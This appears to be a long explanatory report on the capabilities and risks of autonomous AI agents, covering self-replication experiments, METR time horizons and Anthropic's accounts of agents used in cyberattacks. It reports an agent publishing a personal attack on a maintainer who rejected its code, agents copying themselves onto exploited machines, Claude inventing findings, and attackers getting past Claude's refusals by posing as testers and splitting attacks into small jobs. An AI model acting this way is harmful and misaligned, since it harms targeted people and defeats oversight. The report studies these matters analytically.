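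The 81 per cent figure needs qualifying because the Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the agents instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Claude agent therefore produces a Qwen agent, which on these results would succeed at most a third of the time. The Claude agent itself still depends on an account that Anthropic can close.

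The Qwen3.6-27B result may be the more important one for people who want to release an agent and leave it alone. The model outperformed a much larger relative and ran on a single A100, a graphics processor made for data centres. Its copies have everything they need to continue, and no developer can cut them off. At a success rate of 33 per cent, R would exceed 1 if each copy attempted, on average, a little over three suitable targets before somebody shut it down.

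Suitable targets are much easier to find in a laboratory. Palisade's agents moved through machines that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Claude and GPT agents also didn't have to find a model to copy, because Qwen was already stored on the host machine in the test setup, according to the website Live in the Future.

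On the open internet, an agent has to find a machine that has both a weakness it can exploit and a processor big enough for the model. Most web servers have no such processor. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters fill about 54 gigabytes, and moving that much data may attract attention. A running copy slows the machine down and adds to the owner's electricity or cloud bill, which gives the owner a reason to investigate. Palisade measured how often an agent could copy itself when a suitable machine was within reach, but not how many such machines there are or how long a copy would last on one.

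An agent on the internet would have some advantages over one in a test. It could look for targets day and night, and ignore the difficult ones. Still, the outside experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control by itself.

### Could the copies adapt?

Copies that changed over time would be harder to defend against. Computer viruses usually stay as they were written, but biological viruses evolve because copying introduces errors, some of which help the virus. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether language models could also evolve this way.

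Hintze tried several ways for a model to reproduce. It could write a "genome" (a set of instructions for training its offspring), copy its own weights with small random changes, or train a new model on text it had generated. Small models could reproduce and evolve. Selection made them better, adapted them to narrow niches and lowered their mutation rates. Unlike any organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, at which point its descendants stop evolving.

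For a large model, reproducing by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible, so one that spread today would probably copy its weights exactly, as in Palisade's experiment. The copies could still learn from experience by changing their notes or scaffolds, but they would share an underlying model and many weaknesses. A defence that worked against one would have a fair chance of working against the rest. Hintze also found that leading models can write small replicators that evolve, though a small model is much less capable of causing harm.

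### Paying its own way

Palisade's agents broke into the computers they used. An agent could also pay for computers, and some people are trying to build agents that do. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an agent that does online work, pays its running costs from the income and uses the surplus to start copies of itself in the cloud. In the paper's example, the agent is paid $5 for a job such as designing a poster and spends 75 cents on running costs.

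With those illustrative figures, one agent could pay for several others, but the profit margin would be hard to sustain. If anybody can run an agent that designs a poster for 75 cents, competition should push the price of a poster down towards 75 cents. An agent that has to fund itself through legal work would be competing with identical agents whose owners also handle complaints, provide a bank account and step in when something breaks. Crime may pay better, but the agent would also have to deal with fraud investigators.

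Hobbyists have still tried to build agents that support themselves. A programmer known as Sigil created Automaton, open-source software for agents that have to pay for the computers they run on. The rule in its introduction is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In effect, the owner is asking the agent to keep itself running. Sigil also announced the purchase of more servers for the project's Conway Cloud, so a person was still buying the hardware. Anyone can download the software, but this doesn't establish that any agent has supported itself on its earnings for long.

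The rule "pay or stop" gives an agent a reason to seek money, whatever else its owner wants. An owner who adds no harmful goal has no intent in the sense used here, but the agent may still find that dishonest work is the most profitable.

### Agents that owners left running

An owner who pays the bills can already keep an agent running for days. Many people began doing this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a model to services such as email and Slack. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* lists OpenClaw's other main parts as prompts that define how the agent behaves and a timer that lets it act on its own schedule.

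Most of this work is harmless. In September 2026 an OpenClaw agent called Kip, which runs on a small, cheap computer called a Raspberry Pi, got its first correction accepted into OpenClaw's code. According to *The Clawtributor* (2026), a post on Kip's blog, the correction fixed a display problem with long names, and four more of the agent's proposed changes were awaiting review. The blog names Kip's owner, Ben Welsh, so people can take complaints to him. Welsh presumably pays for the agent too.

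In February 2026 another OpenClaw agent, calling itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change under a policy that requires a human to understand and take part in every contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

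The owner later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. According to The Shamblog, the owner supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and later apologized to Shambaugh, as The Decoder reported.

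Shambaugh analysed the agent's GitHub activity on The Shamblog. It continued day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The owner could have sent messages during this time, so the agent ran unaided for at most 59 hours in that stretch. The owner left it running for six days after the attack.

The agent stayed active for 59 hours, which is impressive compared with ChaosGPT, but it was doing a series of short jobs rather than one 59-hour task, so a mistake in one job didn't have to spoil the next. Harassment is also made up of short jobs, so an agent too unreliable to carry out a long plan might still be able to harass people for as long as its owner left it running.

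The owner supplied the agent's virtual machine and used models from several companies. No source gives the running cost, but the owner presumably paid it. In a somewhat confused comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for their models. After the story spread, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, but Shambaugh thought this was probably the work of opportunistic outsiders.

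Nobody can be certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction at 75 per cent, that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person had pretended to be an AI at 5 per cent. The last possibility isn't far-fetched. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

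The agent's instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but they contained nothing about harming anyone. They also let the agent edit them. Shambaugh thinks some of the combative lines probably came from the owner and others from the agent's own edits. If so, an owner's initial goal may be a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing a week later.

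MJ Rathbun's owner denied intending harm. If that account is true, the agent was not a human-launched rogue agent. But Shambaugh argues that if an agent can drift into such an attack, somebody could easily ask for one. The agent did not need to be able to earn money or copy itself, because its owner kept it supplied until Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

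## 2025 and 2026: longer tasks and uneven reliability

MJ Rathbun could keep working for 59 hours because its work consisted of short, separate tasks. A plan to do serious harm more often requires one long task, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. ChaosGPT and the other agents of 2023 were very bad at this kind of work.

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. The agent's chance of completing the plan is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If it gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance is about 78 per cent. Someone who tested both agents on a few single steps would hardly notice a difference. Because a slightly better model can make a far better agent, the failures of 2023 were a poor guide to how long agents would stay incompetent.

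In this calculation, every mistake is fatal. If the agent still goes wrong on 5 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.5 per cent of steps are left with a mistake, and the chance of finishing is again 78 per cent. An agent can therefore become reliable over a long task by getting better at checking its steps, even if it gets no better at the steps themselves.

Some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. A program that crashes usually prints an error message, which the agent can read before it tries again. An agent that misunderstands what its owner wanted gets no such message. An agent that deletes the only backup may notice at once but be unable to restore it. AutoGPT had no routine for checking its work, so even easily repaired mistakes could make it fail.

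### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because steps are awkward to count when one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on most of its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow worker than an ordinary average.

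The agent then attempts each task six times. Its success rate tends to fall as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which slopes smoothly down from 1 towards 0. For a task of length t, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

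A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. The person in the comparison is like a new employee who has never seen the project before, and an experienced colleague would be quicker.

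METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that couldn't recover from mistakes would not get far, so long time horizons are good evidence that agents have learned to repair at least some of their errors.

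### From four minutes to 27 hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the 50 per cent horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, reached an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes that November. A year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than 450 times GPT-4's, for public models on a new, harder set of METR tasks.

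Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates vary with the starting date and the tasks. In January, METR gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons rose from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is a doubling about every four months, though METR changed its tasks in between. At any of these rates, agents could go from useless to useful within a couple of years.

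They have also surprised people who follow the subject professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but the new tasks are harder, so the old ones might have given a higher number.

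The horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set of 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that getting better data by timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

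The trend is better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were consistently too long or too short. Including people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

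A model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. The 80 per cent horizons are much shorter. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that tracks METR's results. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. Between these two models, the 50 per cent horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by a factor of two and a half.

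METR reports very similar trends at the two levels over a longer period, and the gap between these models could be partly noise. Still, the gap is consistent with Opus 4.6's results on the hardest software tasks. Cotra reported that, of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

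### Would a 27-hour agent finish a 500-hour job?

Suppose somebody gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon a job that would take a skilled person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and then leaves the agent to work alone. Its chance of finishing the job depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer than the horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), in which every extra minute of human working time that a task requires carries the same small chance that the agent fails for good. The chance of success then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50 per cent horizon is the half-life. A 500-hour job lasts about 18.5 half-lives, which leaves about three chances in a million of success.

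METR's logistic curve falls more slowly. The February figures for Opus 4.6 imply a value of about 0.53 for b, since its 50 per cent horizon was nearly 14 times its 80 per cent one. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon had the same slope, it would complete about 18 per cent of 500-hour jobs. This table shows the two models side by side. It is an illustration, as no one has measured a 27-hour agent on 500-hour jobs:

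| Length of job | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 66% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 8% | 33% |
| 500 hours | 0.0003% | 18% |

The logistic curve is far more favourable to the agent on long jobs, but less so on short ones. Because its slope is flat, it predicts that the agent has some chance of completing a three-month project but fails one time in seven at an hour's work.

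METR's results are evidence against a single half-life for all tasks. If the failure rate were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one. It was less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a fourteenth for Opus 4.6. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length much more than a single half-life allows. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3 per cent of the tasks.

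Ord's idea may still be right for individual tasks, if each has its own constant failure rate and the rates differ between tasks. As tasks got longer, the agent would fail the difficult ones first and keep succeeding at the easy ones, so its average success rate would fall more slowly than a single half-life predicts.

Agents have completed some long jobs. Cotra mentions a web browser, a compiler for the programming language C and the conversion of a large game, each of which would have taken people weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested. But the jobs were unusually well specified. An agent writing a compiler, for example, can check its work thousands of times along the way by testing whether the compiler translates programs correctly.

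But 18 per cent could easily be too high. It comes from extending a curve to jobs far longer than almost any in the data, and the slope is uncertain. Using GPT-5's slope instead of Opus 4.6's gives about 8 per cent. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after it had published the figures for Opus 4.6. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily, so it increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fitting one curve to the whole range therefore probably understates how quickly success rates fall on long tasks.

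The data are not enough to determine which answer is right, because the two curves agree at the horizon and differ most at task lengths that nobody has tested properly. Three in a million is almost certainly too low as an average over well-specified jobs, but the range of plausible values is still wide.

How much an owner gains from running extra copies of an agent also depends on how its 18 per cent success rate is spread across jobs. If each attempt at any job had an independent 18 per cent chance of success, an owner who ran ten copies on the same job would have an 86 per cent chance that at least one finished. If the agent could always do 18 per cent of jobs and never the rest, ten copies would do no better than one. GPT-5's results lie between these extremes, so extra attempts help, but less than the 86 per cent figure suggests.

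### How long tasks go wrong

Human working time is a convenient measure of task difficulty, but it doesn't explain why an agent failed. In April 2026, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark for lengthening tasks in a controlled way and investigating why agents fail.

The researchers measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, however many actions the agent takes. By this measure, an agent that tries the same broken link 50 times is failing at a short task. They lengthen tasks by inserting steps that the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks into one.

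The study covered more than 3,100 runs of agents on websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined slightly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. In the robot simulations, even slightly longer tasks caused a steep decline. At lengths where agents mostly failed, the better of the two models was no longer much better than the other, except in the robot simulations.

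Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. Several, such as false assumptions and repeated mistakes, had also appeared in AutoGPT. In one example, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. In another, an agent told not to touch sensitive system files later runs a script that deletes one. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the instruction is still in the agent's prompt and the agent only fails to use it.

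Failures of planning, instruction-following and interaction with the environment, together with accumulated errors, made up 72.5 per cent of the total. Memory failures and false assumptions made up the other 27.5 per cent. A language model classified most of the failures. On 40 failures, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types are somewhat blurred.

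The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and that agents need better methods for planning, checking and remembering. They have little evidence for this. They plot results for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, and GPT-5-mini was a small, cheap model even then. Since then, the time horizons METR measures have grown many times over. Better scaffolds presumably contributed, but better models very likely did too. The researchers' account of how agents fail is more likely to remain accurate than their estimate of when agents fail.

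HORIZON also shows why a single number for competence can mislead. The same model can handle a fairly long database task but fail at a short one that uses websites. METR similarly expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Work without an answer key

AI companies train their models heavily on problems whose solutions a computer can check, because a program can then reward right answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

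METR tested this in November 2026 by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good test requires guessing what will be informative, and it may take weeks of use to find out whether the guess was right. Models get little practice at this because automatic rewards are hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

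The models improved on METR's hard-to-score tasks during the year, so weak judgement isn't a fixed limit. But judgement is a different ability from the one the 27-hour figure measures, and an agent can be much better at one than the other.

Data from inside the AI companies point the same way. OpenAI looked at what happened when its researchers handed tasks to agents in the course of their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates of success without human help:

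| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough logistic fit to the October rates gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The same method gives about 50 minutes for March, so the internal horizon doubled roughly every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's. The researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, which would exaggerate the agents' improvement.

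These rates are also evidence against a single half-life. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the success rate should have fallen from 46 per cent to about 21 per cent on the longer tasks, but it fell only to 35 per cent.

Agents were also much better at some parts of the work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. An average success rate would poorly predict performance on either kind of task.

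In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could work under human direction as a "research intern" on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents succeeding less than half the time on much shorter tasks they do alone, because a supervisor who checks in every few hours can catch misunderstandings that the agent wouldn't notice.

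*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. Naam thinks the companies' figures discredit METR's well-known charts. At 80 per cent success, for models of matching ability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models available on 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

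Naam is right that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tasks, but the largest ratios exaggerate the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation at 80 per cent success, whereas METR measured 27 hours at 50 per cent in November. If the best models still had the slope of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5, their 80 per cent horizon would be about two to five hours, which is still 10 to 25 times OpenAI's figure.

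Some of what remains may come from the tasks, because researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, a problem Naam discusses among the objections to the argument. Impossible tasks greatly affect an 80 per cent horizon, since even a perfect agent would never do better than 80 per cent if one request in five were impossible at every length. The companies' figures also describe their own agents, and Anthropic has published less detail about its own.

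Hardly any of this contradicts what METR says about its own chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for posting the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the human workforce. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and are not scored automatically. Software can also pass every test and still be unusable to its owner, and METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of using a program to check for particular outcomes.

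The research organisation Epoch AI tried the same kind of comparison in November 2026 with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### What carries over to a harmful goal

Nobody has published a time horizon for harmful goals pursued in the real world. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but they run in a closed environment with clear instructions. A malicious owner's request can differ from these tasks in several ways, most of which make the agent's job harder.

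Many such goals are vague. "Destroy humanity" doesn't identify a first step or provide a test of whether a step has helped, and ChaosGPT's five goals were no better. An agent with such a goal has to decide what would count as progress, and METR's November results suggest that agents are weakest at this kind of judgement. The owner could supply the judgement by replacing the goal with a series of precise ones, but an owner who can do that well is already a fairly skilled attacker.

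Feedback may also be slow or missing. An agent that tries to turn voters against one another can count replies within the hour, but it may never learn whether anyone changed their mind. If a plan needs laboratory experiments, the agent depends on somebody to carry them out and has to wait for the results. In such cases the agent can't find and correct its mistakes early, so it can't raise a step's success rate from 95 to 99.5 per cent that way.

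Breaking into computers is the main exception. An agent finds out in seconds whether an attempted login worked, and if the target is a copy of some common program, the agent can practise on its own copy first. Hacking therefore shares most features of the tasks on which agents have improved fastest, so the growth in METR's time horizons probably carries over to it better than to any other serious form of attack. Theft and extortion also have a clear result, the money gained, though the agent may have to deal with people to get it.

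An agent carrying out an attack also has to deal with people trying to stop it. In a typical METR task, no one works against the agent, and a mistake only wastes time. In a real attack, a clumsy attempt may lead the target to change its passwords or call the police, after which even a perfect second attempt may fail. Defenders can also change the agent's environment while it works. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is reorganising files when another program moves the folders. The agent mistakes the resulting errors for a temporary fault and carries on. The interference in that example was incidental, but a defender would be trying to confuse the agent.

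Forgotten instructions matter to attackers as well. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an owner told an email agent never to answer outsiders. After hundreds of routine messages, the agent answered a polite one from an outsider. If an attacker's agent similarly forgot to hide its owner's name, the mistake could end the attack and lead the police to the owner. If it forgot a limit on whom to attack, the damage would spread beyond what the owner intended.

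Other differences help the attacker. For example, a message that a fraudster sends to 10,000 people needs to meet a much lower standard than the one Epoch sets for an employee.

An attacker can often choose the job, too. A company that needs a particular program repaired has no use for an agent if that repair is among the third of tasks on which the agent always fails. The same unreliability may hardly bother a thief with a list of a thousand companies, who can abandon the difficult targets and keep the easy ones. Somebody who wants to attack one well-defended bank, or to destroy humanity, can't switch to an easier target.

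## Late 2025 to September 2026: people direct agents at real targets

ChaosGPT could run code, but it couldn't break into other people's computers. About two and a half years later, agents could, and people who meant harm were directing them at companies and governments. These attacks are a harder test of competence than laboratory tasks because somebody was defending the targets.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models the attackers used. Anthropic can examine what the attackers asked Claude to do, but not what they did with other tools.

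### A spying campaign with brief human checks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

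The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as security-firm employees testing defences. They also built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical jobs, which looked legitimate when given to Claude one at a time.

A person started each attack by entering a target. Agents then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote code to exploit them. A person read the results and decided whether to break in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the use of the stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take.

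Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. People therefore contributed about 1 to 14 per cent of the time on these jobs. Anthropic's estimate covers only tactical work, so it presumably excludes building the scaffold.

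The short reviews also let people throw out bad results from the agents. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but a spy agency with a long list of targets can tolerate a low success rate. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. By then the group had apparently given other teams its access to some networks.

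### Doubts about the account

The announcement met a good deal of scepticism. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes experts who questioned how autonomous the operation was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human role and that the announcement was marketing. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* points out that independent researchers had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks.

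Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is speed. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone can type. This shows that software was issuing the commands, but it is weaker evidence that the model was making the decisions, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. The group mostly used standard open-source programs for testing security, which hackers had automated long before language models. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could have used to check its account.

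The independent researchers' experience fits the details of Anthropic's account better than the headline. A few successes in about 30 attempts, with some invented findings, is roughly what one would expect from mediocre agents under competent supervision. The critics were probably right that the people mattered more than "80 to 90 per cent" suggests. But even mediocre agents let a small number of operators attack many organisations at once.

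### Agents that rebuilt detected malware

In September 2026, Anthropic published a much longer account of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it includes technical traces for several of the groups.

One was a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

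The operators used agents at nearly every stage, including to keep their malware (software written to do harm) working. Security products recognise a lot of malware by its known features. Once a product recognises a piece of malware, the attacker has to rewrite it, which used to take skilled people time. In this operation, agents watched for signs that a product had detected the malware, then changed, rebuilt and rechecked it until the products no longer recognised it.

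Like programming, this job suits an agent because each attempt has a clear result. Scheduled programs also ran unattended, renewing the group's stolen access and collecting files from victims' cloud storage. People refined the agents' instructions and chose each target.

Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who now have to work harder than the attackers in each round. The qualification is fair, because rewriting a program changes its appearance more easily than its behaviour. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya advises clients to counter AI-written malware with products that look for suspicious behaviour instead of known malware.

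### Two hundred victims through one company

Other attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects that several of them were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One suspected affiliate broke into a business software supplier and through it took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate cloud environments in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all the work.

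The people gave the agents broad objectives, such as finding out what a stolen password could open. If an approach failed, they told Claude to keep trying others (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). They often didn't understand the systems they were breaking into and left the details to the agents. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking". In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

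The agents needed less skill than the figure of 200 customers suggests, because the attackers broke into one company that had access to the others' data. A skilled human crew with the same access could have taken the same data, though probably more slowly. Anthropic also gives more evidence of the theft than of any profit from it. One attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. Those sums are small compared with the ransoms such groups demand.

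The case of another criminal, a Russian speaker, shows how much the choice of target matters. This attacker found a method that worked against one AI company, and agents made it easy to try the same method on about 30 others in roughly four days. The attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

### Did the attackers need to be skilled?

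Anthropic draws a strong conclusion from these cases: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, passed a similar message on to the technology press. If it is true, the number of people who could carry out a serious attack has grown enormously. But most of the attackers in the report had relevant skills or experience already:

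| Attackers | Signs of existing skill | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Methods consistent with a state intelligence operation; a large custom toolkit | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Links to a collective with a record of large data thefts | About 200 customers through one software firm |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted |
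| Lone French-speaking activist | Background unknown | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

The students seem to have had some relevant experience. The former intern was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the group ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. It takes some knowledge to set up such a system and to judge which of its findings are real.

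The activist's case comes closest to supporting Anthropic's claim. In the spring of 2026, the activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors. Claude helped write and debug code to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The activist then built a search engine where visitors could look up, by name, people connected with a political movement. A few years ago this would probably have taken a team. It's hard to tell how much the activist knew beforehand, because having a custom tool is no longer good evidence of skill.

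The cases show that one skilled person can now do the work of several, but not that a beginner can. Anthropic writes that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling", which is a narrower claim than its heading makes. The vibe hackers do show that agents can replace a hacker's familiarity with the victim's particular systems, but the hackers still knew where to get stolen passwords, what data was worth taking and how to extort a company.

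Published cases can't show how much agents help beginners, since a beginner who tried and got nowhere would be unlikely to appear in them.

The skilled attackers also made careless mistakes, which agents don't necessarily prevent even when they do much of the work. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates built a system to search 1.8 million Android apps for exposed login details but left the address of one of the attack servers exposed.

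### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a broader study that gives some idea of what less prominent attackers do. Anthropic's researchers examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

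Preparing attacks was much more common than carrying them out. About two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. As the year went on, the accounts used Claude more for work inside networks and less for phishing.

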